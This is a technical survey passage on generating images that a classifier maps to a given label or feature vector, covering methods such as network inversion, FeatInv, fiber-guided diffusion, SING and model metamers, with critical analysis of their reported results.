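With ten classes, the largest entry of $P$ is usually around 0.3. Weighting the two terms equally therefore gives a target confidence of about 0.65, which differs from the target of either term alone.

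The last two terms, cosine similarity and feature orthogonality, are meant to prevent collapse. Suppose all features have length one. If every image in the batch is the same, the average cosine is 1, and the cosine term pushes the images apart. However, the cosine term is lowest when the features sum to zero, which also happens if half the batch is one image and the other half is an image with exactly opposite features. The orthogonality term prevents this because it penalizes two opposite clusters nearly as much as complete collapse, and falls to zero only when all the features are at right angles to each other.

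Both terms are limited because they measure variety in the classifier's features. Two images that look different but have the same features count as duplicates, so neither term rewards the generator for varying what the classifier ignores. The terms also count two images that look alike as different if a faint pattern makes their features differ.

### Samples without a realism prior

The generator in network inversion is a stack of up-convolutions (layers that enlarge a small array into an image), not a diffusion model, and it produces each image in a single pass. It has no realism prior, because it is trained without real images and no term in the loss depends on whether its output looks real.

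Suhail and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). To analyse the classifier's features, they trained the generator until the classifier gave over 95% of the generated images the requested label. They describe these images as unlike anything in the training data. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the classifier's internal features down into simpler patterns, they also found that generated images and training images of the same class activated different patterns.

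The variety of the images is harder to judge. Each column in the published grids comes from a separately trained generator, so the images in a row could differ even if every generator produced only one image per class. Suhail and colleagues report that a larger cosine weight makes a single generator's images more varied, but they leave measuring this to future work.

Without a prior, the weights in the loss determine which part of the class region the samples come from. In the two-Gaussian example, the classifier is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)$ and the true class follows $N(2,1)$. Cross-entropy alone pushes every sample as far to the right as the input range allows. A generator that perfectly satisfies the KL term stays close to the boundary, because the conditioning vectors mostly represent uncertain predictions. About 95% of its samples for the class lie between 0 and 0.69, an interval that contains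 only 7% of the true class. Neither set of samples is very informative about typical members of the class.

GANs were used to suppress static before diffusion models were, but Suhail and Sethi's generator does not suppress it. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) helps explain the difference. It studies attacks that reconstruct typical members of a class by searching the images that a pretrained GAN can produce. The gradients of ordinary classifiers often point largely away from this set of images, and restricting the search to the set removes that part of the gradient. Suhail and Sethi's generator has no such restriction, because training uses the classifier's gradient to change which images the generator can produce.

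Suhail and colleagues had to add five more terms to the loss to get images that resemble the training data. Two require the label to stay the same when the image changes slightly, one favours images where the classifier's loss has a small gradient with respect to its weights, and two penalise noise and invalid pixel values. The images became recognisable, but they got worse as the classifier's training set grew. The noise penalty acts as a hand-designed prior, so the images no longer depend on the classifier alone.

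### Confidently classified counterfeits

In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) modified the method to produce unfamiliar images that the classifier labels with high confidence. They replaced the soft conditioning vector with a one-hot vector, which has a one for the requested class and zeros elsewhere. The KL term then reduces to $-\log Q_k$, which is the cross-entropy, so the KL and cross-entropy terms no longer conflict. But every request for a given class now uses the same vector, so only $z$, dropout and the two diversity terms are left to keep the images varied.

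Suhail and Sethi describe the classifier as almost perfectly confident on the same four datasets. They print a confidence beside each example image but give no average or success rate. Earlier work with evolved static had already shown that a classifier can be confident about meaningless images. The generator is faster because it can produce more such images without a new search.

### Feeding the samples back as a rejection class

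A large supply of bad inputs is also useful for training. Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a "garbage" class to the classifier for inputs that belong to none of the real classes. This class initially contains only Gaussian noise. After each pass through the training data, the researchers generate images for every class, add them to the garbage class, and continue training. The finished classifiers assigned between 77% and 90% of images from other datasets to the garbage class, and their accuracy on their own test sets ranged from 84.5% to 98.1%.

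Adding every generated image becomes a problem once the generator starts producing good digits, because the classifier then has to reject images that look like its own training data. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, add only the images about which the classifier is uncertain. TIE stands for training, inversion and exclusion. With $n$ real classes, the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ simplifies to

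$$U(p)=\frac{n+1}{n}\Bigl(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr)$$

The uncertainty is 0 for a completely certain prediction and 1 when all $n+1$ classes are equally likely. An image goes into the garbage class if its uncertainty exceeds the training data average by more than half a standard deviation. Training lasts 20 rounds, each adding about 1,000 images per class.

The table compares TIE with a classifier whose garbage class contains only the original noise. The last two columns show the share of images from five other datasets that each classifier assigned to the garbage class, given as a range across the datasets.

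| Trained on | Accuracy on its own test set, with TIE | Rejected with TIE | Rejected with noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 89.5–99.4% | 23.4–36.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.6% | 85.2–96.3% | 27.2–39.4% |
| SVHN | 89.4% | 84.2–94.9% | 23.1–40.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 81.4–97.8% | 25.1–46.9% |

The gain is large and does not reduce accuracy on the original task, but the remaining errors are not always easy to catch. Suhail and colleagues tried to catch the outside images that TIE still assigned to a real class, using a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images. For the MNIST classifier, a threshold based on distance in feature space let through less than 1% of them. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the best of four measures let through about two thirds of those from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Even on MNIST, a threshold on the uncertainty $U$ let through between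 7% and 46%, depending on the dataset. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's claim that every genuine image receives higher confidence than any misclassified outside image.

The exclusion rule also leaves static out of the garbage class if the classifier labels it with near certainty, because its uncertainty is then low. This is the kind of image that the counterfeits paper set out to produce. Over the rounds, the generated images change from noise into recognisable members of each class. But they all come from one generator that trains alongside the classifier, and a fresh search might still find such static, as it did after retraining in the 2014 experiments.

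TIE changes the classifier during training, so its samples reflect the classifier it produces, not one already in use. This training makes the images realistic by moving much of the static out of the class regions. When the classifier is fixed, the generator has to make the images realistic.

### Fine-tuning a diffusion model to the posterior

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, train a diffusion model to sample from the posterior, $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$. They start with a copy of a pretrained model and adjust it with a loss called relative trajectory balance. For a complete denoising path $\tau$ that ends in the image $x_0$, the loss is

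$$\bigl(\log Z+\log q(\tau)-\log p(\tau)-\log p(c\mid x_0)\bigr)^2$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability density of the path under the original model, $q(\tau)$ is its density under the copy, and $Z$ is a single number learned during training. If the loss is zero on every path, then $Z\,q(\tau)=p(\tau)\,p(c\mid x_0)$. Adding up all the paths that end in the same image gives $Z\,q(x_0)=p(x_0)\,p(c\mid x_0)$, so the copy samples from the posterior. $Z$ is then the share of prior samples that would receive the label if one drew labels from the classifier's probabilities.

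The loss needs only the classifier's probability for the finished image. It doesn't use Tweedie's estimate or the classifier's gradient, so it avoids the errors of plug-in guidance. A rare class is still difficult because few paths reach it at first. But training can use paths from any source, including ones made by adding noise to known members of the class. For example, *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) favours high-scoring examples from a stored collection during training.

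Venkatraman and colleagues trained one copy per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding about 3% to the original model's parameter count and training for 1,500 iterations on one GPU. On MNIST, the average log probability of the requested class was $-0.17$, compared with $-2.16$ for DPS, the plug-in method. On CIFAR-10, it was $-2.16$, compared with $-3.60$. DPS has higher diversity on both datasets in their table, although they write that their own samples were the most diverse. The higher diversity is not an advantage, because the DPS samples stayed close to the prior and so probably included many images of other classes.

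The CIFAR-10 result suggests that training had not reached the posterior. If the ten classes are equally common under the prior, the average of $-\log p(c\mid x)$ over exact posterior samples from all ten classes equals the average entropy of the classifier's predictions on prior samples. This entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain and $\ln 10\approx2.30$ when it considers all ten classes equally likely. An average of 2.16 would therefore require a classifier that is almost completely unsure about ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The guarantee applies only when the loss reaches zero, and 1,500 iterations were probably too few to get there.

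### Conditioning a diffusion model on features

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) gives the generator much more information than a label. It computes a photograph's feature map in the subject classifier and generates new images that should have the same feature map. A feature map is a grid of vectors, each describing one part of the image. *FeatInv* uses the last grid before the pooling layer, which averages the vectors into one. For ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 pixel inputs, the grid has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each.

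The generator is MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion that works at 256 by 256 pixels. Its weights stay fixed, and a ControlNet, a trainable side network, feeds in the features:

1. Enlarge the feature map to 32 by 32 positions by interpolation.
2. Convert it with a small convolutional network to the 320 channels that the diffusion model uses internally.
3. Pass it through trainable copies of the diffusion model's blocks, and add their outputs to those of the original blocks.

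The connecting layers start at zero, so the system initially behaves exactly like MiniSD. Training uses ImageNet training images and the ordinary diffusion loss, with the features of the clean image as an extra input. The text prompt describes only a high-quality, detailed, professional image and, unlike the prompt in ECED, does not name the class.

To test the method, Neukirch and colleagues took ten validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and generated one new image from each original. The table shows how well the generated images matched the originals. Feature similarity is the cosine between corresponding positions of the two feature maps, where 1 is a perfect match. "Same label" is the share of generated images that the classifier gave the same label as the original, and "in top five" is the share for which the original's label was among the classifier's five most probable.

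| Classifier | Conditioned on | Feature similarity | Same label | In top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | full map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | full map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | full map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.56 |
| ResNet-50 | pooled vector | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled vector | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | pooled vector | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.21 |

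ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network and SwinV2 is a vision transformer. With full maps, between 19% and 37% of generated images leave the class region and have to be discarded. The diffusion loss doesn't prevent this because it never compares the features of a generated image with the target.

ResNet-50 computes its label from the pooled vector alone, so a perfect generator given that vector would produce an image with the same label every time. Only 22% of those images keep their label, and this must be due to the generator's errors rather than information lost in pooling, though Neukirch and colleagues argue that pooled features are too coarse.

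The same problem affects their comparison of classifiers. They attribute the weaker ResNet-50 results mainly to the nature of its features. But when they replaced the small convolutional network for SwinV2 with a different encoder, the share of images with the same label fell from 81% to 55%, even though the classifier was unchanged. Low similarity can therefore mean either that the generator is a poor fit for the classifier or that the classifier keeps little information.

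Neukirch and colleagues also passed each set of images through the other classifiers. Images generated from SwinV2 features kept ResNet-50's label 77% of the time, compared with 63% for images generated from ResNet-50's own features. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it is a reason for caution when studying a single classifier, because images that closely resemble the original photograph will keep their label under almost any good classifier.

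FeatInv can also sample from a whole class region if it starts from many photographs with the chosen label. If those photographs are draws from the prior and the generator is perfect, the generated images are new samples from the cut-off prior, the same distribution as the photographs. The method will not produce kinds of images whose features are unlike those of all the starting photographs.

One can also edit the features before generating. For example, Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of the feature map to 25% of its strength, generated images from the original and edited maps with the same random seed, and compared the pixels. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, the comparison highlighted the sky, the head and breast, or the branches, depending on the component. An edited map may not correspond to any real image, in which case the diffusion model fills in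 plausible details. Strengthening a component worked less well, and they suspect that it pushed the features beyond the range seen in training.

### When training is worth the cost

FeatInv took 45 to 60 hours of training on two L40 graphics processors for each classifier, and Neukirch and colleagues trained about five times as many models while developing it. Generating 10,000 images then took roughly 12 hours on one processor, or 4.3 seconds per image. Plug-in guidance took 33 seconds per image in tests by Wallace and colleagues. If the timings were comparable, FeatInv would use less total processor time, including training, after about 11,000 to 15,000 images. The hardware and diffusion models differed, so this is only a rough estimate.

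| Method | Set-up for each new classifier | Cost per image | Source of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network inversion | Train a small generator | One pass through the generator | None |
| Relative trajectory balance | Fine-tune a diffusion model for each class | One ordinary denoising run | Pretrained diffusion model |
| FeatInv | 45–60 hours on two processors, for each layer studied | 4.3 s | Pretrained diffusion model |
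| Plug-in guidance | None, apart from tuning | 33 s | Pretrained diffusion model |

Retraining is the main obstacle when the classifier keeps changing during development, because each new version makes the trained generator out of date. Guidance can use the new version immediately. Neukirch and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing FeatInv model for each new classifier, which might reduce the amount of training needed, but by how much is unknown.

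Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, recommend using guidance to check classifiers during development and trained generators to compute statistics that require many samples. On a coloured version of MNIST, guidance matched the target features more closely, while trained diffusion models reproduced the intended distribution slightly better. Their experiments never required enough samples for guidance to use more computation than training and sampling from a generator.

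## Sampling inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart

Two images with the same label can produce very different outputs. A digit classifier may be 99% sure of one "3" and 40% sure of another. Fixing the whole output, or a vector of features inside the network, picks out a narrower set of inputs than fixing the label. Let $\phi(x)$ be the chosen output or feature vector. The fiber of a value $h$ is the set of inputs that the network maps to exactly that value:

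$$\phi^{-1}(h)=\{x:\phi(x)=h\}$$

The classifier computes its label from $\phi(x)$, so all members of a fiber have the same label, and a class region is a union of many fibers. Differences between members of the same fiber cannot affect anything the network computes from $\phi(x)$.

### How large a fiber is

Suppose an input has three numbers, and a network computes the features $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=\max(x_3,0)$. It returns label A if $h_1>h_2$ and label B otherwise. The input $(1,2,1)$ has features $(3,1)$ and label A. Its fiber is the line of points $(1+t,\,2-t,\,1)$ for every number $t$. The class region of A is three-dimensional, because small changes to any of the three numbers do not change the label.

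If the Jacobian $J$ of the features has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood, then

$$\dim\phi^{-1}(h)=\dim x-\mathrm{rank}\,J$$

At $(1,2,1)$ the rows of the Jacobian are $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so the rank is 2 and the fiber has dimension $3-2=1$. At $(1,2,-1)$ the second feature stays at zero under small changes to the input, so its row is zero. The rank falls to 1, and the fiber's dimension rises to 2 because $x_3$ can now take any negative value. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts dimensions the same way for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where units that output zero also enlarge the fiber.

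For an MNIST classifier, fixing ten independent logits leaves 774 dimensions, as in the earlier linear example. Fixing the probabilities instead leaves 775, because they sum to one. A ResNet-50 turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into 2,048 pooled features, so its feature fibers have at least 148,480 dimensions wherever the formula applies. As before, finding the realistic images in a fiber requires a prior.

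### Fidelity and consistency

Rousselot and colleagues aim to sample from the prior restricted to a fiber. They start from an original image $x$, generate new images $\tilde x$, and measure the fiber loss:

$$L_{\text{fiber}}=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|^2$$

Continuous features never match exactly, so samples only come near the fiber. Fidelity is how close they are to it, and consistency is how well they follow the intended distribution along it. Consistency matters when someone wants to know how common a variation is.

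A fiber has no volume, so the distribution of inputs on it depends slightly on the definition used. One natural definition is to keep only inputs whose features lie within a small tolerance of $h$, then shrink the tolerance to zero. More inputs fit within the tolerance where the features change slowly, so the density along the fiber is proportional to $p(x)/\sqrt{\det(JJ^\top)}$, not $p(x)$. A conditional generator trained on pairs of images and features learns this distribution.

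Fiber loss has no natural unit, so Rousselot and colleagues compare it with the loss of the nearest other image in the dataset. A generated image with a lower loss than this neighbour can show something that searching the dataset could not. To estimate consistency on real images, they generate samples for many originals and compare the pooled samples with the prior. This comparison has a serious gap because it would not detect a sampler that returned every original unchanged. Such a sampler would have a fiber loss of zero and its pooled samples would match the prior perfectly, but it would reveal nothing about any fiber.

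### Guiding a diffusion model to a fiber

Earlier methods trained a conditional generator for each network under study. Rousselot and colleagues avoid this by using the fiber loss as the terminal cost in NDTM, which optimises a small correction to the noisy image at every denoising step. They usually take four to eight gradient steps per correction, and found that guidance was most useful in the middle of denoising, around steps 700 to 400 of 1,000.

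For ImageNet, a guided sample takes an estimated 1.8 minutes on an A40 graphics processor. A conditional diffusion model takes an estimated 0.3 minutes per sample after about 14,000 minutes of training, so it takes less total time than guidance beyond roughly 9,300 samples, excluding tuning time.

On ImageNet, the basic method sometimes produced garish colours and excessive texture. The target features came from a sharp photograph, while the sampler compared them with the features of Tweedie's estimate, which is blurred early in denoising. Guidance therefore tried to reproduce the effect of fine detail in an image that could not yet contain any. The remedy is to blur the target to the same degree at each noise level $t$:

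1. Add noise to the original image $x$ to get $x'_t$.
2. Compute Tweedie's estimate for $x'_t$ and for the current sample $x_t$.
3. Use the squared distance between the features of the two estimates as the terminal cost:

$$\bigl\|\phi(\hat x_0(x_t))-\phi(\hat x_0(x'_t))\bigr\|^2$$

The samples then had more natural colours and textures. But the new loss requires an original image, so it cannot work from a feature vector alone. The samples may also copy too much of that image. Two photographs with identical features can have different features once they are blurred, in which case the loss is lower for the original's layout than for another equally valid one.

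Rousselot and colleagues checked for this leak with coloured digits. They gave 5,000 different digits the same background colour and sampled from their fibers, which should contain many colours. The samples were not biased towards the original colour, with or without the remedy. This also rules out copying, at least for digits. On ImageNet, they compared their samples by eye with those from an earlier conditional diffusion model, which seemed to recover about as much of each original.

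### A benchmark with known fibers

The coloured digits come from a version of MNIST designed so that the right answer is known. For each of the three colour channels, the program draws a background value $c$ from a distribution with three peaks and gives the digit the value $(c+0.5)\bmod 1$, so a background of 0.7 goes with a digit of 0.2. The subject network removes the colours by inverting this rule, then encodes the grey image almost without loss. Each fiber contains one digit shape in every permitted colour combination and has three dimensions, one for each channel.

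A wrong combination of background and digit colours raises the fiber loss. If the background is 0.7 but the digit is 0.3 rather than 0.2, removing the colours gives the digit a brightness of $(0.3-0.7)/(0.2-0.7)=0.8$ instead of 1. Consistency is the KL divergence between the sampled and true distributions of background colour.

With a prior trained on correctly coloured digits, guidance gave better fidelity here than trained diffusion models but slightly worse consistency. Adding the fiber loss when training conditional generators brought their samples closer to the fiber. This takes little compute for generators that produce an image in one pass, but a diffusion model would have to run its denoising process during training.

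NDTM's consistency was worse when its prior was trained on digits whose foreground and background colours were independent. Rousselot and colleagues suggest that guidance repaired mismatched pairs by changing the background, which distorted the background distribution. Some of this distortion may be correct. Let $p(c)$ be the density of background values, and suppose the digit values keep their usual distribution but are independent of the background. A matching pair then has prior density $p(c)\times p(c)$, so a perfect sampler would draw backgrounds in proportion to $p(c)^2$. This would raise the share of the narrow peak at 0.5 from 35% to over 60%, so even a perfect sampler would look inconsistent when measured against $p(c)$.

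A low fiber loss can also be misleading. Rousselot and colleagues tried to improve finished samples with about 100 further gradient steps. When they adjusted pixels directly, the loss fell because of faint changes to individual pixels, much as in an adversarial attack. When they adjusted the code of a variational autoencoder instead, the colours moved towards a valid combination and the digit kept its shape.

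### Natural images and conflicting cues

The table gives average fiber losses for several networks. The fiber loss is a squared distance, so the last column shows the square root of the ratio of the two losses. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels. The three networks tested on chest X-rays are described below.

| Network | Images | Fiber samples | Nearest neighbour | Relative distance |
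|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 273 | 1,225 | 47% |
| DINOv2 | Conflicting cues | 487 | 1,069 | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | Conflicting cues | 38.1 | 74.9 | 71% |
| BiomedCLIP classifier | Chest X-rays | 4.9 | 23.3 | 46% |
| ConvNeXt classifier | Chest X-rays | 1.2 | 10.9 | 33% |
| Qwen-2B vision encoder | Chest X-rays | 5.5 | 17.8 | 56% |

All the samples are closer to the fiber than the nearest neighbour is, but some remain far from it. The ResNet-50 samples are still 71% as far away as the neighbour, so the network may detect a given difference between a sample and its original.

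On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the DINOv2 samples kept the image's orientation and the main object's position. DINOv2 is trained to produce similar features for differently cropped and altered versions of a photograph, so one might expect it to discard some of this information. But applying such alterations to the originals gave a fiber loss of 440, higher than the 273 of the generated samples. The earlier conditional diffusion model led to the same conclusion about self-supervised networks without using blurred targets, so the preserved layout is less likely to be a side effect of the blurring.

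The images with conflicting cues combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Rousselot and colleagues sampled from the fibers of DINOv2 and of ResNet-50's pooled features, then classified the originals and the samples with a separate ConvNeXt. It predicted the shape label for 25% of the originals and 35% of the DINOv2 samples. They conclude that DINOv2 encodes these images more by shape.

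The diffusion model may cause some of the increase. It was trained on ordinary photographs, so it could replace an artificial texture with a more natural one. That would make the shape easier to recognise regardless of what the features contain. The ResNet-50 samples are a better baseline than the originals because they come from the same diffusion model. Adding noise to the originals and denoising them without guidance would show how much the diffusion model changes the result by itself.

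The ResNet-50 samples did not show the strong preference for texture that people have found in the labels the model assigns. Rousselot and colleagues infer that the pooled features retain shape information but the last layer makes little use of it. This is plausible, though less certain because the samples lie some distance from the fiber. Sampling once with the pooled features fixed and once with only the logits fixed would test the inference. If it is right, shape should vary more in the second case.

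### Comparing two medical classifiers

Rousselot and colleagues trained two classifiers to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large labeled dataset. One adds a small classification head to BiomedCLIP, a pretrained biomedical image model whose weights stay fixed. The other is a ConvNeXt trained end to end. The BiomedCLIP classifier had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the ConvNeXt had 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

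Here, images in the same fiber need only share the same five logits. A grey image of 384 by 384 pixels has 147,456 numbers, so the classifier leaves at least 147,451 directions free. Rousselot and colleagues took originals that both classifiers labelled correctly, sampled from one classifier's fiber, and checked whether the other still gave the same labels. The two often disagreed on these samples. In the same test, two identically trained ConvNeXt classifiers agreed much better.

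They then looked at originals without cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, for which the other classifier labeled a sample as showing the condition. Some of the changes that ConvNeXt flagged in the BiomedCLIP samples were clear and medically important, while those that BiomedCLIP flagged in the ConvNeXt samples were mostly unclear. This fits the difference in AUROC, but searching for disagreements also finds mistakes by the classifier doing the checking. Radiologists who label the samples without knowing where they came from could separate those mistakes from changes that the classifier being checked missed.

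The twin classifiers' agreement on labels shows only that samples from one model's fiber usually stay in the other model's class regions, which are far larger than its fibers. This is weaker support than it seems for Rousselot and colleagues' conclusion that identically trained models tend to share fibers.

### Did the encoder lose the heart's position?

In situs inversus, the organs are mirrored and the heart lies on the right side of the body. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tend to describe such X-rays as if the anatomy were typical. To find out whether the vision encoder loses this information or the language model fails to use it, Rousselot and colleagues sampled from the fiber of a situs inversus X-ray under the vision encoder of Qwen-2B. The selected samples all had the heart on the left, which they take as a sign that the encoder stores the heart's position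 weakly or not at all.

The absence of right-sided hearts from the samples is weak evidence about the encoder, because the prior rarely generates them. Suppose one in 10,000 of the prior's images has the heart on the right. If the encoder's features do not depend on the side, about one in 10,000 fiber samples will have it there. If the features do depend on the side, and raise the odds of a right-sided heart by a factor of 100, only about 1% of the samples will show one. In both cases, a handful of samples would probably all have the heart on the left.

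Fiber loss is better evidence. The losses for situs inversus were comparable to those for typical anatomy, which were about 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3.0 in a small set of images. If moving the heart changed the features a great deal, samples with the heart on the wrong side should have had clearly higher losses. However, a spread of 3.0 would hide a contribution of one or two units, which a language model might still be able to use. Guidance may also have added faint patterns that imitate the features of a right-sided heart. Slightly blurring the samples and measuring the loss again would help detect such patterns.

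The following controls would separate the encoder's contribution from the prior's:

| Control | If the features do not depend on the side | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the original and measure its fiber loss against the unmirrored version | Far below 5.5 | Possibly well above 5.5 |
| Mirror each left-sided sample and measure its loss again | About the same on average | Lower, because the heart is now on the right |
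| Retrain the prior with half its X-rays mirrored, then sample again | Hearts on both sides about equally often | Nearly all hearts on the right |

Any lettering on the X-rays must be covered first, since mirroring reverses it. A high loss in the first control could also come from the patient's posture, so only a low loss is conclusive. The retrained prior provides the clearest test because it no longer favors left-sided hearts. Samples drawn without guidance should confirm that it produces both sides equally often. A further check is to repeat the procedure with a network trained specifically to detect the side; if the samples still show the wrong side, the sampler is at fault.

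A simpler check, which needs no generated images, is to train a linear classifier on the encoder's features to distinguish mirrored from unmirrored X-rays. High accuracy on new patients would show that the features contain information about the side, although a vision-language model might still fail to use it.

On the present evidence, the encoder probably does not represent the heart's position strongly. The experiment does not establish that the information is gone.

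### What the last layer ignores

For the last layer, no sampling is needed to find which feature changes have no effect. This layer multiplies the feature vector $f$ by a matrix $W$ and usually adds a constant to each logit. Its null space contains every direction $v$ with $Wv=0$. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f=(2,1,0)$$

Without the constants, the logits are $(2,1)$. The direction $(1,1,-1)$ lies in the null space, so $(3,2,-1)$ and $(1,0,1)$ also give logits of $(2,1)$.

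Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, attach meanings to such directions with the help of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. Their method, SING, works as follows:

1. Find the null space of $W$ with a singular value decomposition, which separates the directions that affect the logits from those that do not.
2. Remove the null-space part of an image's features $f$ to get $\tilde f$, which has the same logits.
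3. Translate $f$ and $\tilde f$ into CLIP's image space with a linear map fitted to many images.
4. Measure the angle between the two translations, called the image score.
5. Measure how much the angle to a text such as "an image of a jellyfish" has changed, called the attribute score.

A high image score with a low attribute score for the correct class means the last layer ignores large changes in appearance that have little to do with the class. Yadid and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 feature vectors for each. DinoViT, a vision transformer, had the best ratio between the two scores, and a ResNeXt-101 had the worst. The researchers interpret a high attribute score as class information leaking into the null space. The leak may be harmless, because the rest of the feature vector can contain the same information.

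They also moved features within the null space towards a chosen text. Starting from sports cars, they aimed for "jellyfish" and adjusted each step to give an image score of 40 degrees. The attribute score was 5.0 degrees for DinoViT and between 9.2 and 12.4 for the other four. They conclude that DinoViT is the most resistant to this manipulation.

A simpler explanation is that DinoViT has a much smaller null space. The code in the supplement to *Make it SING* gives DinoViT 1,024 features. With 1,000 classes and a full-rank $W$, its null space has only 24 dimensions, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and a null space of 1,048 dimensions. A direction that points towards "jellyfish" is much harder to find among 24 dimensions than among 1,048. A fairer comparison would restrict every classifier to a random 24-dimensional subspace of its null space.

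SING also does not produce members of a fiber. Only its feature vectors are equivalent, although the abstract describes the results as equivalent images. Yadid and colleagues pass the translated vectors to UnCLIP, an image generator built on CLIP, and stress that the resulting pictures are only illustrations. The translation is approximate, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the true CLIP vector in their validation test, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. The subject classifier is not guaranteed to give the pictures the original logits.

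Some of the altered feature vectors may not be the features of any image. ResNet-50's pooled features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. If the example above described such a network, no image could have the features $(3,2,-1)$. To test a vector $\tilde f$, one could use it as a target for FeatInv, or for guidance with the original form of the fiber loss, and then measure the loss. A high loss would suggest that no image has these features, though the generator could also have failed to produce an image that does.

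### Walking along a fiber

SiMEC applies the same idea to the whole network and moves through actual inputs. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, introduced it for one-dimensional fibers, and Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extended it to any number of dimensions. With ordinary distances in the output space, the algorithm computes the matrix

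$$g=J^\top J$$

For a small change $v$ to the input, $v^\top g\,v$ is approximately the squared change in the output. This matrix is the pullback metric, which measures distances between inputs by how far apart their outputs are. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the null directions. The walk has four steps:

1. Compute $g$ at the current input and find its null eigenvectors.
2. Combine them at random to get a direction.
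3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. Repeat from the new input.

A random walk is necessary because a grid would need too many points. Benfenati and Marta calculate that a grid on a 774-dimensional MNIST fiber would require about $10^{2329}$ points after ten rounds.

Each step follows a straight line, so the walk drifts away from a curved fiber. Suppose the output is $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and the walk starts on the circle where the output equals 1. Each tangent step of length 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, which reaches 2 after 100 steps. Smaller steps reduce the drift, and a root-finding step can return the input to the fiber.

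In a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each of many small regions, so a walk that holds them fixed does not drift from their starting values until it crosses into another region. The 2024 version stops when $g$ changes suddenly. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $g$ would have about 23 billion entries. Instead of storing it, one can draw a random vector and remove its component in the span of the logits' gradients, which takes one backward pass per logit.

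A related algorithm, SiMExp, moves along directions that change the output, so it passes from one fiber to another. Alternating between SiMEC and SiMExp explores more of the class region. SiMEC keeps the entire output fixed, not just the label, and reaches only the part of the fiber connected to its starting point. The 2021 paper is therefore imprecise when it describes SiMEC's set as containing every point with a particular label.

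Benfenati and Marta also hope that such walks will produce realistic new examples of a class. Without a prior, this is unlikely for images, because a random combination of hundreds of null directions is mostly noise.

### Model metamers

In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that both look the same yellow. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc et al., 2023) applied the idea to trained networks. A model metamer is an input optimised to reproduce the activations that a natural image or sound causes in a chosen layer. The method starts from noise and uses gradient descent to reduce the difference in activations, without a learned prior.

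In the results that Xu and colleagues summarise, people tried to sort metamers from more than a dozen vision networks into 16 classes. They could recognise many of those that matched early layers, but metamers for deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance, about 6%. Recognition of spoken words fell in the same way for metamers from two auditory networks. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable than any other change Feather and colleagues tried, but did not make them fully recognisable.

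These results go further than the earlier finding that class regions contain static, because the metamers match a whole layer of activations, not just a label. They do not show how much of a fiber is unrecognisable, because the fiber also contains the natural image, and an optimiser that starts from noise tends to stop at a member near its starting point. Comparisons between networks are more informative, since the optimiser starts from the same kind of noise for every network.

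#### Matching several networks at once

People tended to recognise the metamers that other networks also recognised, which suggests that the unrecognisable ones depend on quirks of a single network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) therefore optimised each image for several networks, taking ten gradient steps for one before moving to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. It matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

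Metamers for a set of four convolutional networks remained recognisable to other networks even at the deepest of these layers. The classifiers that judged them had a mean accuracy of 0.48, 0.55 and 0.42 at the three depths, whereas deep-layer metamers in most of the group's previous experiments had scored below 0.2. Metamers for adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks recognised them less often. Those for ordinary transformers were neither natural-looking nor easy to recognise.

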